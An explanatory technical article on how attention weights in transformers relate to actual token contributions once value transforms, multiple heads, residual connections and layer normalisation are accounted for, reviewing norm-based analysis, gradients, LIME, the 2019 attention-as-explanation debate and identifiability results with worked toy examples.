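# Interpreting multi-head attention with layer normalisation and residual connections

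## What does a transformer block compute, and what do attention diagnostics read from it?

A transformer is a neural network that represents a sequence of items, usually pieces of text, as a sequence of vectors, updates those vectors layer by layer, and makes a prediction from the result. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and it now underlies most language models. Its characteristic operation is attention, in which each position in the sequence takes in information from other positions, in proportions that the network computes afresh for every input. These proportions, called attention weights, are numbers between 0 and 1 and are easy to plot. In the same paper, Vaswani and colleagues suggested that inspecting them might make models more interpretable.

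An attention weight is an intermediate value, and several operations follow it before the block produces its result. Yet a typical attention analysis assumes that the weight on a token represents that token's contribution to the result, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. Judging this assumption requires the whole calculation, which is short enough to write down.

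### From tokens to the output of one head

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a learned vector for each token and, in the original design, adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. We write xᵢ for the vector at position i and d for the number of entries in it. In the original transformer d was 512, and in large models it reaches the tens of thousands.

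An attention head multiplies each of these vectors by three learned matrices, which gives every position a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at each position j and divides by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key. (Without the division, dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and training slows down.) The result is a score sᵢⱼ for each pair of positions. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total:

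αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The weights for position i are therefore positive and sum to 1. The full table of αᵢⱼ is the head's attention pattern on that input. Models that generate text from left to right set the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes those weights zero. BERT, the Google model used in much of the early interpretability work, doesn't mask later positions, so each token can attend in both directions.

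Next the head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and passes the total through an output matrix. Matrix multiplication distributes over sums, so it makes no difference if one applies the output matrix to each value first. Kobayashi and colleagues write the head output in that form:

headᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

W_V and b_V are the matrix and bias that produce the value, and W_O is the output matrix. The vector f(xⱼ) is the transformed value of token j, which is what the head would add if it put a weight of 1 on that token. Queries and keys affect the head's output only through α, and the value and output matrices affect it only through f. Where a head takes information from is therefore separate from what it takes, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses.

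From here on, we use a toy case with two tokens, A and B, and vectors of four numbers. At position B, the scores are 1.39 for A and 0 for B. Their exponentials are about 4 and 1, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The transformed values are f(A) = (0, 1, 0, −1) and f(B) = (0, 6, 0, −6), so the head output at B is 0.8 f(A) + 0.2 f(B) = (0, 2, 0, −2).

### Many heads and a residual connection

One layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices. The original transformer used eight, with keys and values of 64 numbers each, on the reasoning that a single head has to average over everything it attends to, whereas several can pick up different kinds of information from different places. Vaswani and colleagues describe the combination as a concatenation: string the eight results together into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that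 this is the same as a sum. Cut the large matrix into one block per head, and the product becomes each head's result times its own block, added up:

Attn(xᵢ) = Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ)

The superscript h marks the head. Concatenation and the sum give identical results, but concatenation suits the hardware better and the sum is easier to interpret.

To this the model adds the vector that was there before:

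yᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(xᵢ)

This residual connection carries xᵢ past the attention heads unchanged, with a weight of exactly 1 that attention maps don't show. In BERT, it contributes much more to the sum than attention does. In the toy example, if x at position B is (3, 1, −1, 1), the sum is y = (3, 3, −1, −1).

A feed-forward layer follows attention. It multiplies each position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It works on each position separately, so tokens exchange information only through attention. The feed-forward layer also has its own residual connection. An attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer together make up a transformer block. The standard-size BERT stacks 12 blocks, and GPT-3 stacks 96. Every attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output to a running sum at each position, which Elhage and colleagues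 call the residual stream.

### Layer normalisation and where it sits

The last component keeps the size of these sums under control. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced it as a way to make training faster and steadier. For a vector y,

LN(y) = (y − m(y)) / s(y) ⊙ γ + β

where m(y) is the mean of the d numbers in y, s(y) is their standard deviation, ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry, and γ and β are a learned gain and bias. (Implementations add a tiny constant under the square root in s(y) to avoid division by zero.) The mean and standard deviation run over the entries of one position's vector, never over tokens. In the toy case m(y) = 1 and s(y) = 2, so with a gain of 1 and a bias of 0 the output is (1, 1, −1, −1).

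Models differ in where they put this step. The original transformer and BERT normalise after each residual addition, an arrangement known as post-norm:

x′ = LN(x + Attn(x)), then x″ = LN(x′ + FF(x′))

GPT-2 and most later language models normalise the input of each sublayer instead, which is pre-norm:

x′ = x + Attn(LN(x)), then x″ = x′ + FF(LN(x′))

Pre-norm models apply one more normalisation after the last block, just before the prediction. Researchers switched to pre-norm because it made training easier. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a post-norm model to translate German into English. It scored about 34 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, with the usual slow start to the learning rate, but only 8.45 without it. Pre-norm models achieved results comparable to the higher score without the slow start.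 Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, call pre-norm the current standard, and *Peri-LN* (2025) describes Meta's Llama 3 as a pre-norm model.

The difference matters for interpretation. In a pre-norm model, the residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything that heads and feed-forward layers have added since. Each sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream, so the α and f in the formulas above apply to LN(xⱼ) rather than xⱼ. The stream itself is normalised only once, at the end. In a post-norm model, every block normalises the stream twice. A vector that a head adds in the first block of a 12-block BERT therefore passes through 24 normalisations, even if it travels only along the residual connections.

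Two variants turn up often enough to need a mention. RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

RMSNorm(y) = y / √(Σₖ yₖ² / d) ⊙ γ

RMSNorm has no bias. When the mean of y is zero, it gives exactly the same result as layer normalisation with zero bias. Otherwise the results differ, and RMSNorm turns the toy vector (3, 3, −1, −1) into about (1.34, 1.34, −0.45, −0.45). Zhang and Sennrich found that models trained with RMSNorm performed about as well and ran 7 to 64 per cent faster. The difference matters less for interpretation than it might seem, because subtracting the mean is a linear operation. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) explains when the subtraction can be folded into earlier linear layers, so that RMSNorm can replace layer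 normalisation without changing the model's predictions. The other variant, Peri-LN, normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) explains. It therefore divides the outputs of all the heads in a layer by a shared factor before their sum reaches the residual stream.

### Splitting a normalised sum into its parts

Suppose y is a sum of vectors yⱼ, one for each head, say, or one for each token. Layer normalisation looks as if it would scramble them, but Kobayashi and colleagues show that it splits over the sum exactly. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one can subtract each part's own mean from that part. All the parts then share the divisor s(y) and the gain γ, and the bias is left over once at the end:

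LN(y) = Σⱼ [(yⱼ − m(yⱼ)) / s(y) ⊙ γ] + β

This decomposition is exact. It writes the output of a post-norm attention block at position i as the sum of the other tokens' contributions through the heads, token i's own contribution through the heads, token i's contribution through the residual connection, and a bias not attributed to any token. RMSNorm splits in the same way, without the means and the bias.

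In the toy case there are three parts. The residual connection supplies (3, 1, −1, 1), whose mean is 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by 2 gives its share, (1, 0, −1, 0). Token A's share through the head is (0, 0.4, 0, −0.4), and token B's is (0, 0.6, 0, −0.6). The three shares add up to (1, 1, −1, −1), as expected.

The divisor s(y) is the standard deviation of the whole sum, so it depends on every term in it. Doubling the head output to (0, 4, 0, −4) raises s(y) from 2 to about 3.16. The residual vector has not changed, but its share shrinks to (0.63, 0, −0.63, 0). Removing the head lowers s(y) to about 1.41, and the same residual vector then has a share of (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). The split is exact for one run of the model, with its particular value of s(y), but it does not give the effect of removing a part, because that changes the divisor for all the others.

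This dependence on the input also makes layer normalisation nonlinear. A common response is to use a frozen scale, which means holding s(y) at the value it had in a given run. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, leave normalisation out of their equations because for a fixed input it is close to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) with a scalar rescaling, most of which can be absorbed into neighbouring matrices. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) uses a related method for another purpose, replacing the variance with its expected value over inputs. Freezing the scale loses some accuracy when studying the effect of removing a component, because normalisation creates ties between components, which *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* lists among the obstacles to interpreting a model.

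Elhage and colleagues write that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure", and a lot of later work relies on this claim. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects that the stream is only additive. Adding a vector v at one layer does not simply change the stream at a later layer by v, or by any simple function of v, because every feed-forward layer and every normalisation in between responds nonlinearly, and later heads also read from other positions. The objection seems right. The stream in a single run is still a sum of its components, but predicting what an intervention will do requires separate evidence.

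### What the common diagnostics leave out

One more term is necessary before the list. At the end of the model a final matrix converts the last vector at a position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax over the logits gives the predicted probabilities. Diagnostics differ in how far along this calculation they take their reading, and so in how much of it they miss:

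- An attention map plots the weights of one head on one input, and leaves out the transformed values, the other heads, the residual connection and layer normalisation.
- A head average takes the mean of the weights over the heads of a layer, which brings in the other heads but still leaves out the transformed values, the residual connection and layer normalisation.
- Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, mixes each layer's attention matrix half and half with an identity matrix and multiplies the results across layers, so it includes the residual connection at an assumed share and leaves out transformed values, layer normalisation and feed-forward layers.
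- Norm-based analysis measures the length of the vector that each token adds, at first for the attention heads alone and, since Kobayashi and colleagues extended it, for the residual connection and layer normalisation too, with the feed-forward layers still left out.
- Direct logit attribution takes the vector that a head adds to the final residual stream and computes how far it raises or lowers a chosen logit, under a frozen scale and without anything that later layers do in response to the head.
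- Ablation removes a head's output, or puts an average in its place, and runs the rest of the model again, so it leaves out no component, but the change it measures mixes the head's own contribution with the reactions of everything downstream.

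## What do attention weights tell us when there is only one head?

With a single head, no residual connection and no normalisation, token j contributes αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) to the output at position i. An attention map shows αᵢⱼ but not f(xⱼ).

### Weight times transformed value

How much this omission matters depends on f. Take three tokens, A, B and C, and suppose that position C attends to them as follows:

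| Token | Weight | Transformed value | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) | (0.08, −0.08, 0, 0) | 0.113 |
| B | 0.1 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) | 0.141 |
| C | 0.1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The head output is (0.18, −0.18, 0, 0). B supplies 56 per cent of it, although A has eight times B's weight on the attention map. C has the same weight as B but supplies nothing.

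Attention weights rank contributions correctly if all the transformed values have the same length. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) studies a head that nearly meets this condition, because its value matrix is the identity and its tokens are random Gaussian vectors, which are all about equally long in high dimensions. In a trained model, the transformed values need not have equal lengths.

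Lengths are also incomplete because they ignore direction. In the example, A and B push the output in the same direction. If f(A) were (−0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) instead, both lengths would stay the same, but the contributions would nearly cancel and leave an output of (0.02, −0.02, 0, 0).

### How much transformed values vary in practice

The example has a tenfold gap between f(A) and f(B). To see what happens in a real model, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, ran 992 passages from Wikipedia through the standard-size BERT. For each of its 144 heads they recorded the weights, the lengths of the transformed values, and the lengths of the products. (BERT has all the other components too, but the output of each head is still a weighted sum, so one can make the comparison head by head.)

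Within a head, the standard deviation of the length of f(x) was on average 22 per cent of the mean. Tenfold gaps are unusual, although in the head with the widest spread the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Most of the variation comes from the value and output matrices, which stretch some directions more than others. The input vectors' lengths varied by only 12 per cent.

Some of this variation is systematic, so it distorts an attention map more than random variation of the same size, which would only blur it a little. BERT's input contains a separator token, [SEP], after each passage, and earlier studies had found that many heads give it a great deal of weight. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the weight on [SEP] and the length of its transformed value. (A rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 to 1.) The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS],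 a token at the start of the input that classifiers use for their prediction, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. So the tokens with the largest weights tend to have short transformed values, and the product of the two is small. This fits an otherwise puzzling 2019 finding by Kevin Clark and colleagues that changing the weights on [SEP] hardly affected BERT's predictions. Ordinary words have no such offset, so an attention map restricted to them is noisy but doesn't systematically reverse their order of importance.

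Rarer words also had longer transformed values. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and that length was 0.75, whereas the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was 0.06. Special tokens and punctuation, which are very common, account for part of this contrast. Without them, the correlation is 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight.

Translation offers an outside standard for comparing weights with lengths. People can mark which German word corresponds to which English word, and researchers had tried to recover these pairs from attention weights, with poor results. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to translate German into English. For each English word they picked the German word with the largest weight, then repeated this with the longest contribution, and compared both sets of pairs with human alignments. The error rates below are for the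 best layer, averaged over five training runs:

| English word that the German word should match | By weight | By length of contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The word the model is about to produce | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word the model has just taken in | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Lengths do better than weights in both rows. On the same task, the dedicated alignment programs fast_align and GIZA++ scored 28.4 and 21.0. The improvement again came mainly from a special token, the end-of-sentence marker, which attracted large weights but had a short transformed value. Still, the choice of English word makes a bigger difference than the choice between weights and lengths. The test is also indirect, because a model could translate well without relying on the word pairs that annotators would mark.

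### From the head output to a prediction

Even the right length doesn't measure the effect on a prediction, because a final layer turns the head output into a score, and some directions in that output may not affect the score. If the layer added the first two numbers of the output vector, A and B in the example above would both contribute zero, however long their vectors were.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the relationship for a small sentiment classifier with one attention layer, no residual connection and no normalisation. It takes the head output at [CLS], and a linear layer converts this to a single number L, which is positive for a favourable review. Their model averages over K heads. With K = 1 it reduces to

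L = Σⱼ αⱼ rⱼ

where rⱼ is the readout of token j, the amount that it would add to L at a weight of 1.

A standard way to score a token's importance is to take the gradient, which describes how L responds to small changes in the token's vector. Changing xₜ alters what token t supplies, and it also alters its attention score and therefore the weights. The formula has a term for each effect:

gradient of L with respect to xₜ = αₜ u + αₜ (rₜ − L) w

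Here u combines the value matrix with the final layer, so that rⱼ = u · xⱼ, and w combines the query at [CLS] with the key matrix, so that w · xⱼ is the attention score of token j. (The model has no biases, and token t is any token other than [CLS].)

The term αₜ u is the effect with the weights held fixed. Since u is the same vector for every token, the length of this term is proportional to αₜ within a given input.

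The other term comes from the softmax. Raising the score of token t increases αₜ at the rate αₜ(1 − αₜ) and decreases every other weight αₛ at the rate αₛαₜ. The sum of these changes, each multiplied by its token's readout, is αₜ(rₜ − L). Because the weights sum to 1, extra attention to a token raises L only if its readout is above L, the current weighted average of the readouts.

Suppose the final layer in the three-token example reads off the first number of the head output. The readouts are 0.1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and L is 0.18. A contributes 0.08 of this, but raising A's attention score would lower L, at a rate of 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.18) = −0.064, because it would shift weight from B to A.

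Both terms contain the factor αₜ, which helps explain why weights and gradients tend to correlate in such a model. If a token's readout is close to the average, the softmax term nearly vanishes and the gradient is almost proportional to the weight. Lopardo and colleagues caution that this needn't hold in deeper models.

The weights also don't show whether a token raises or lowers L, because a weight is always positive, whereas a readout can have either sign. The word "boring" might get a large weight in a review because it pushes L down, and an attention map would highlight it in the same colour as "delightful". The length of the gradient loses the sign too. The dot product of the gradient with the token's vector, called gradient times input, keeps the sign because the term αₜ u becomes αₜ rₜ, the token's contribution to L.

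A token with a readout of zero, such as C in the example, adds nothing to L, whatever its weight. But its gradient is not zero. It still includes αₜ u, because changing the token's vector could change its readout, and −αₜ L w, because giving this token more weight leaves less for the others. Deleting C and letting the softmax redistribute its weight would raise L from 0.18 to 0.20. Deleting A instead would give B and C weights of 0.5 each and raise L to 0.5, even though A's own contribution was positive. So even with one head, removing a token that contributes positively to L can raise L.

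LIME, a widely used explanation method, is based on removal. It makes many copies of a text, replaces a random set of words in each with a placeholder, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from which words are present, and the coefficient of each word is its importance. Lopardo and colleagues prove that for one head and a long text without repeated words, the coefficient of the word at position t is approximately

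(3/2) (αₜ rₜ − α′ₜ r′ₜ)

where the primes mark the weight and readout of the placeholder at the same position. LIME thus compares a word's weight times readout with the same product for the placeholder. The sign survives, and if the readout is zero, αₜ drops out of the formula altogether. Lopardo and colleagues count this as an advantage over attention maps. Their proof relies on the text being so long that changing one word has little effect on the total in the softmax, which would be a poor assumption for three tokens.

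They also tried a classifier with six layers of six heads, which the theorem doesn't cover. On one negative film review, the correlation between the LIME coefficients and the average weights in the first layer was −0.42. It rose to 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the coefficients. This is only one document, but we would expect this result if the weights reflect how strongly words matter and not in which direction.

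### The 2019 debate over attention as explanation

These formulas followed several years of argument, mostly about older models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. The recurrent network, a bidirectional LSTM, reads a text in both directions and produces a hidden vector for each position. The attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction. Each hidden vector can also contain information about the surrounding words, which turned out to be very important.

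*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) sets two conditions for treating attention weights as a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects what the model computed. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace tested both conditions on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

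For the first condition they used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between weights and gradients was about 0.4 on single sentences from film reviews, 0.37 on full reviews, and only about 0.1 on the task of distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts. Deleting one word at a time and recording the change in the output gave similarly weak agreement with the weights. On most datasets, the gradients and the deletion results agreed better with each other than with attention.

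They then replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word on its own. The correlations with gradients rose to 0.69, about 0.65 and about 0.65 on the same three tasks. Jain and Wallace had held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, which leaves only the αₜ u part of the later formula. In the word-by-word model, their measure is essentially the size of the weight times the readout, up to a bias, so it should track the weights fairly well. The lower correlations with the LSTM suggest that the mismatch comes mostly from the hidden vectors. If the vector at a position also describes other words, a weight on that position is not a weight on the word there. Jain and Wallace proposed this explanation themselves.

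For the second condition, they shuffled the weights of a trained model 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). The weights they found often differed by close to the maximum possible amount. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Records of diabetic patients were an exception, probably because a few words there are almost enough to determine the diagnosis.

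Some of this is arithmetic, since different weights can produce the same output. In the three-token example, weights of 0, 0.18 and 0.82 also give L = 0.18, although A now gets no attention and most of it goes to C, which contributes nothing. The film reviews average 179 words, and a review of that length has 179 weights that can vary while a single output stays the same.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the search for alternative weights. A central objection was that the search chose weights freely for each text, whereas a trained model computes them with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. The search therefore hadn't produced a model that would attend in this way. They also argued that attention could provide one explanation among several, so finding another didn't refute it.

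Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. For the first, they retrained the models with equal weights on every position to check whether the tasks needed attention at all. On two news datasets this made little difference: F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Where equal weights do just as well as learned ones, shuffled weights would be expected to as well, so they dropped the news datasets from their other tests.

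They next trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much those values alone change the attention weights. The weights varied little on the single-sentence reviews but a lot on records of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found for those records less remarkable.

To find out whether the weights carry information about individual words, they then gave them to a simple network that looks at each word in isolation. This network had to average its results using weights from elsewhere. The last column of the table uses weights from an adversary, a model trained to imitate the original predictions with different attention:

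| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Weights from the LSTM model | Weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Single-sentence reviews | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

Attention weights from the ordinary LSTM model were more useful to the simple network than weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights therefore contain some information about which words matter, even outside the model that produced them.

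The remaining test was to train the adversary, which was a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's search. A single set of parameters had to produce different weights across a whole dataset while keeping the predictions the same. This was harder than adjusting the weights for each text separately, but on all four datasets Wiegreffe and Pinter obtained models with clearly different attention and about the same F1 as the originals. On full film reviews, the adversary in the table scored 0.905 on its own predictions, but the word-by-word network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. This is probably because the adversary's LSTM had moved information about the informative words to other positions, where the attention layer picked it up.

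The results of the two papers are compatible. Jain and Wallace were right that a heat map doesn't establish which words a prediction depended on, though the trained adversaries are better evidence for this than their own search. Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that ordinary weights are far from arbitrary. The remaining disagreement was about the word "explanation". The existence of other accounts is no objection if an explanation only has to be plausible and help a reader, but it is an objection if the explanation has to be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that the adversaries should give pause to anyone looking for faithful explanations in attention. The usefulness of the weights to another network doesn't show that they are faithful, since weights can pick out relevant words without describing how the LSTM used them.

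### Why training links weights to important words

Ordinary training so often leads to sensible attention, which is odd if models with misleading attention predict just as well. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, explain this by the order in which a model learns. At the start the attention weights are nearly equal, and the model learns which words go with which label from how often they occur together. This gives some words larger readouts than others. Training then shifts weight towards the words whose readouts favour the correct label. This follows from the softmax term above: for a text with a positive label, raising a token's score helps if rₜ is greater than L.

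To test this, Snell and colleagues trained models with the weights frozen at equal values and recorded the readout at each position. They then found the position that a normally trained model weighted most. In 53 per cent of full film reviews, that position was among the top 5 per cent by readout in the frozen model. The same was true of 65 per cent of newsgroup posts and 20 per cent of single-sentence reviews, compared with 5 to 8 per cent by chance. Learning the readouts first therefore explains a good part of where attention ends up, but much less on short texts.

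The explanation depends on information about a word staying at its own position, and Snell and colleagues built a task in which it does not. Each input was a sequence of 40 numbers, and the correct answer was "positive" if the number 1 appeared in it. Early in training with equal weights, the position of the 1 had the largest readout. After long training, the last position had the largest readout, and the readout at the 1 was no larger than average. A head that attended to the last position could then classify the sequence correctly, even though its attention map would highlight a number with no bearing on the answer.

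## What changes when several heads write to the same sum?

With one head, token B supplied 56 per cent of the output at position C on an eighth of A's weight. Now we add a second head, with its own weights and its own transformed values:

| Token | Weight, head 1 | Contribution, head 1 | Weight, head 2 | Transformed value, head 2 | Contribution, head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (0.08, −0.08, 0, 0) | 0.1 | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1) | (0.08, −0.08, 0.1, −0.1) |
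| B | 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | (−0.125, 0.125, 0, 0) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| C | 0.1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The layer's output, (0.08, −0.08, 0.1, −0.1), comes entirely from A. Head 1 adds a vector for B and head 2 adds its exact opposite, so the two cancel. Yet B makes the largest contribution in head 1 and has the largest weight in head 2.

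### Combining heads into one number per token

Anyone who wants a single attention map for the layer has to combine the heads somehow. Four obvious ways of doing so disagree about B:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of weights | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Maximum of weights | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Sum of lengths | 0.255 | 0.283 | 0 |
| Length of the sum | 0.181 | 0 | 0 |

B scores the same as A on the average and the maximum, and higher on the sum of lengths. It scores zero only on the length of the sum, which adds the vectors before measuring them. The length of the sum can never exceed the sum of lengths, and the two are equal only if all the heads' vectors point in the same direction. The length of the sum can be smaller even when the vectors don't cancel. A's two vectors are at right angles, so the sum of their lengths is 0.255 but the length of their sum is 0.181.

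The sum of lengths is still useful because it shows how much the heads write about a token before anything cancels. If we removed head 2, B would again supply 56 per cent of the output, and the length of the sum doesn't show this.

Complete cancellation like this is peculiar to the toy example. BERT's twelve heads are each 64 numbers wide and share a space of 768 dimensions. If the layer's output matrix is invertible, no head can write a nonzero vector that the other heads could exactly cancel. But the heads' subspaces can lie at small angles to each other, so long vectors can still add up to a short one. Contributions can also cancel completely along any single direction, such as the one that determines a particular logit.

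A little algebra shows what an average of weights loses. Pick one such direction, and let r be a token's readout in each head, as in the single-head case. The token's contribution per head is then

mean(α r) = mean(α) × mean(r) + covariance(α, r)

where the means and the covariance run over heads. If the readout is the first number of the vector, B's readouts are 1 and −0.125. The product of the means is 0.45 × 0.4375 = 0.197, the covariance is −0.197, and the contribution is zero. An averaged map shows mean(α) and nothing else. The covariance is large when the heads that attend to a token take something different from it than the other heads do.

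For one review given to the trained film-review classifier of Lopardo and colleagues, the average and the maximum of the attention weights both ranked "popular" as the most important word. Neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods ranked it first. All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against the film.

An average across heads also includes heads whose attention patterns hardly depend on the text. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, trained a model with 124 million parameters and stopped halfway to find the quarter of its heads whose patterns varied least between inputs. They replaced each head's attention weights with a fixed pattern based on its average, then resumed training. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, ended up only 0.77 per cent higher than without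 the replacement. When they picked the heads at random, the increase was nearly twice as large. The fixed heads still moved information about the text, because their values depended on it, but their attention maps reflected only position.

### Why narrow heads leave the weights undetermined

Using several heads also creates a problem of width, because a transformer usually divides its dimensions among its heads, so more heads means narrower ones. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls a head's attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and proves that they aren't identifiable once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the head is wide.

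The argument is short. A head of width w squeezes each token into a value of w numbers before the output matrix expands it again. All the transformed values therefore lie in a space of at most w dimensions, however many tokens there are. Now change the weights at one position by amounts δ₁, …, δₙ. The output stays the same if

Σⱼ δⱼ f(xⱼ) = 0

which amounts to at most w independent equations in n unknowns. The new weights must also sum to 1, so the δⱼ must sum to zero, which adds one more equation. At least n − w − 1 independent directions of change remain. The weights can't be negative either, but a softmax never produces an exact zero, so there is always room for a small step in any of these directions. The rest of the model receives the same vector as before and makes the same prediction.

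Head 1 of the toy example shows how large such a step can be. Its transformed values are all multiples of (1, −1, 0, 0), so they span one dimension, and three tokens leave 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 free direction. The weights

(0.8 − t, 0.1 + 0.1t, 0.1 + 0.9t)

all produce the output (0.18, −0.18, 0, 0). Depending on t, the weight on A can be anything from 0 to 0.91.

The table below compares two ways of using 768 dimensions, and gives the minimum number of free directions for the weights of one head at one position:

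| Tokens | One head of width 768 | Each of twelve heads of width 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 0 | 63 |
| 512 | 0 | 447 |
| 1,000 | 231 | 935 |

At 512 tokens, BERT's maximum, the single wide head could have identifiable weights, whereas the weights of the twelve narrow heads can change in 5,364 independent directions at every position without changing the heads' summed output. In a model that generates text from left to right, each position attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the problem grows as the text gets longer.

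One can read a head's attention weights off any run, but can't infer them from what the head does. Two quite different attention maps can describe heads with identical effects on the same input.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues split each row of attention weights into two parts. One part lies in the null space, the set of all vectors δ for which Σⱼ δⱼ f(xⱼ) = 0, so it adds nothing to the output. The other part is the effective attention.

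In head 1, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) become (0.018, 0.178, 0), which produce the same output, since 0.018 × 0.1 + 0.178 × 1 = 0.18. The weight on C is now zero, as it should be. However, the new weights add up to only 0.196, and in other cases some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, "efficient attention", which is unique and still gives a probability distribution. Brunner and colleagues had considered such a constraint but rejected it, because the result would no longer separate cleanly into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't.

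Brunner and colleagues tested effective attention on BERT with Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Below 64 tokens it was identical to ordinary attention, as the theory predicts, and the correlation between the two fell as the passages got longer. Effective attention did not show ordinary attention's peaks on the separator token [SEP] in the middle layers and on punctuation in the last layers. In one head in layer 4, removing the weight on special tokens revealed a link between "make" and a "them" 48 positions earlier, although Brunner and colleagues warn against reading much into a single example.

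The results for [SEP] agree with the norm-based analysis of BERT, which found that [SEP]'s transformed values are short. They agree because effective attention has the smallest sum of squares of all the weights that reproduce the output, and a token with a short transformed value contributes little to the output per unit of weight.

But this also makes effective attention an unreliable guide to where the output came from. In head 1, A supplied 0.08 of the 0.18, or 44 per cent. With the effective weights it would supply 1 per cent, because the projection moves nearly all of A's part to B, whose transformed value points the same way and is ten times as long. Effective attention is good for showing that a large weight may not have mattered, but αf(x) from the actual run is a better measure of what each token contributed.

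### Can queries and keys produce the alternative weights?

Brunner and colleagues allow any alternative attention weights that are positive and sum to 1. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that a real head might be unable to produce these alternatives, because it has to compute its weights from queries and keys.

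The full table of scores for n tokens has rank at most d_k, because each score is a dot product of vectors of length d_k. This means that all the table's rows are combinations of d_k rows. Taking the logarithm of a table of weights recovers the scores, up to a constant added to each row. If the recovered table has rank above d_k whatever the constants are, no queries and keys of length d_k could have produced those weights.

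To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small sentiment classifier with heads of width 64 and used film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they randomly generated 1,000 alternative weight tables using Brunner and colleagues' method. Every table required a score matrix with rank above 64, so the head could not have produced it.

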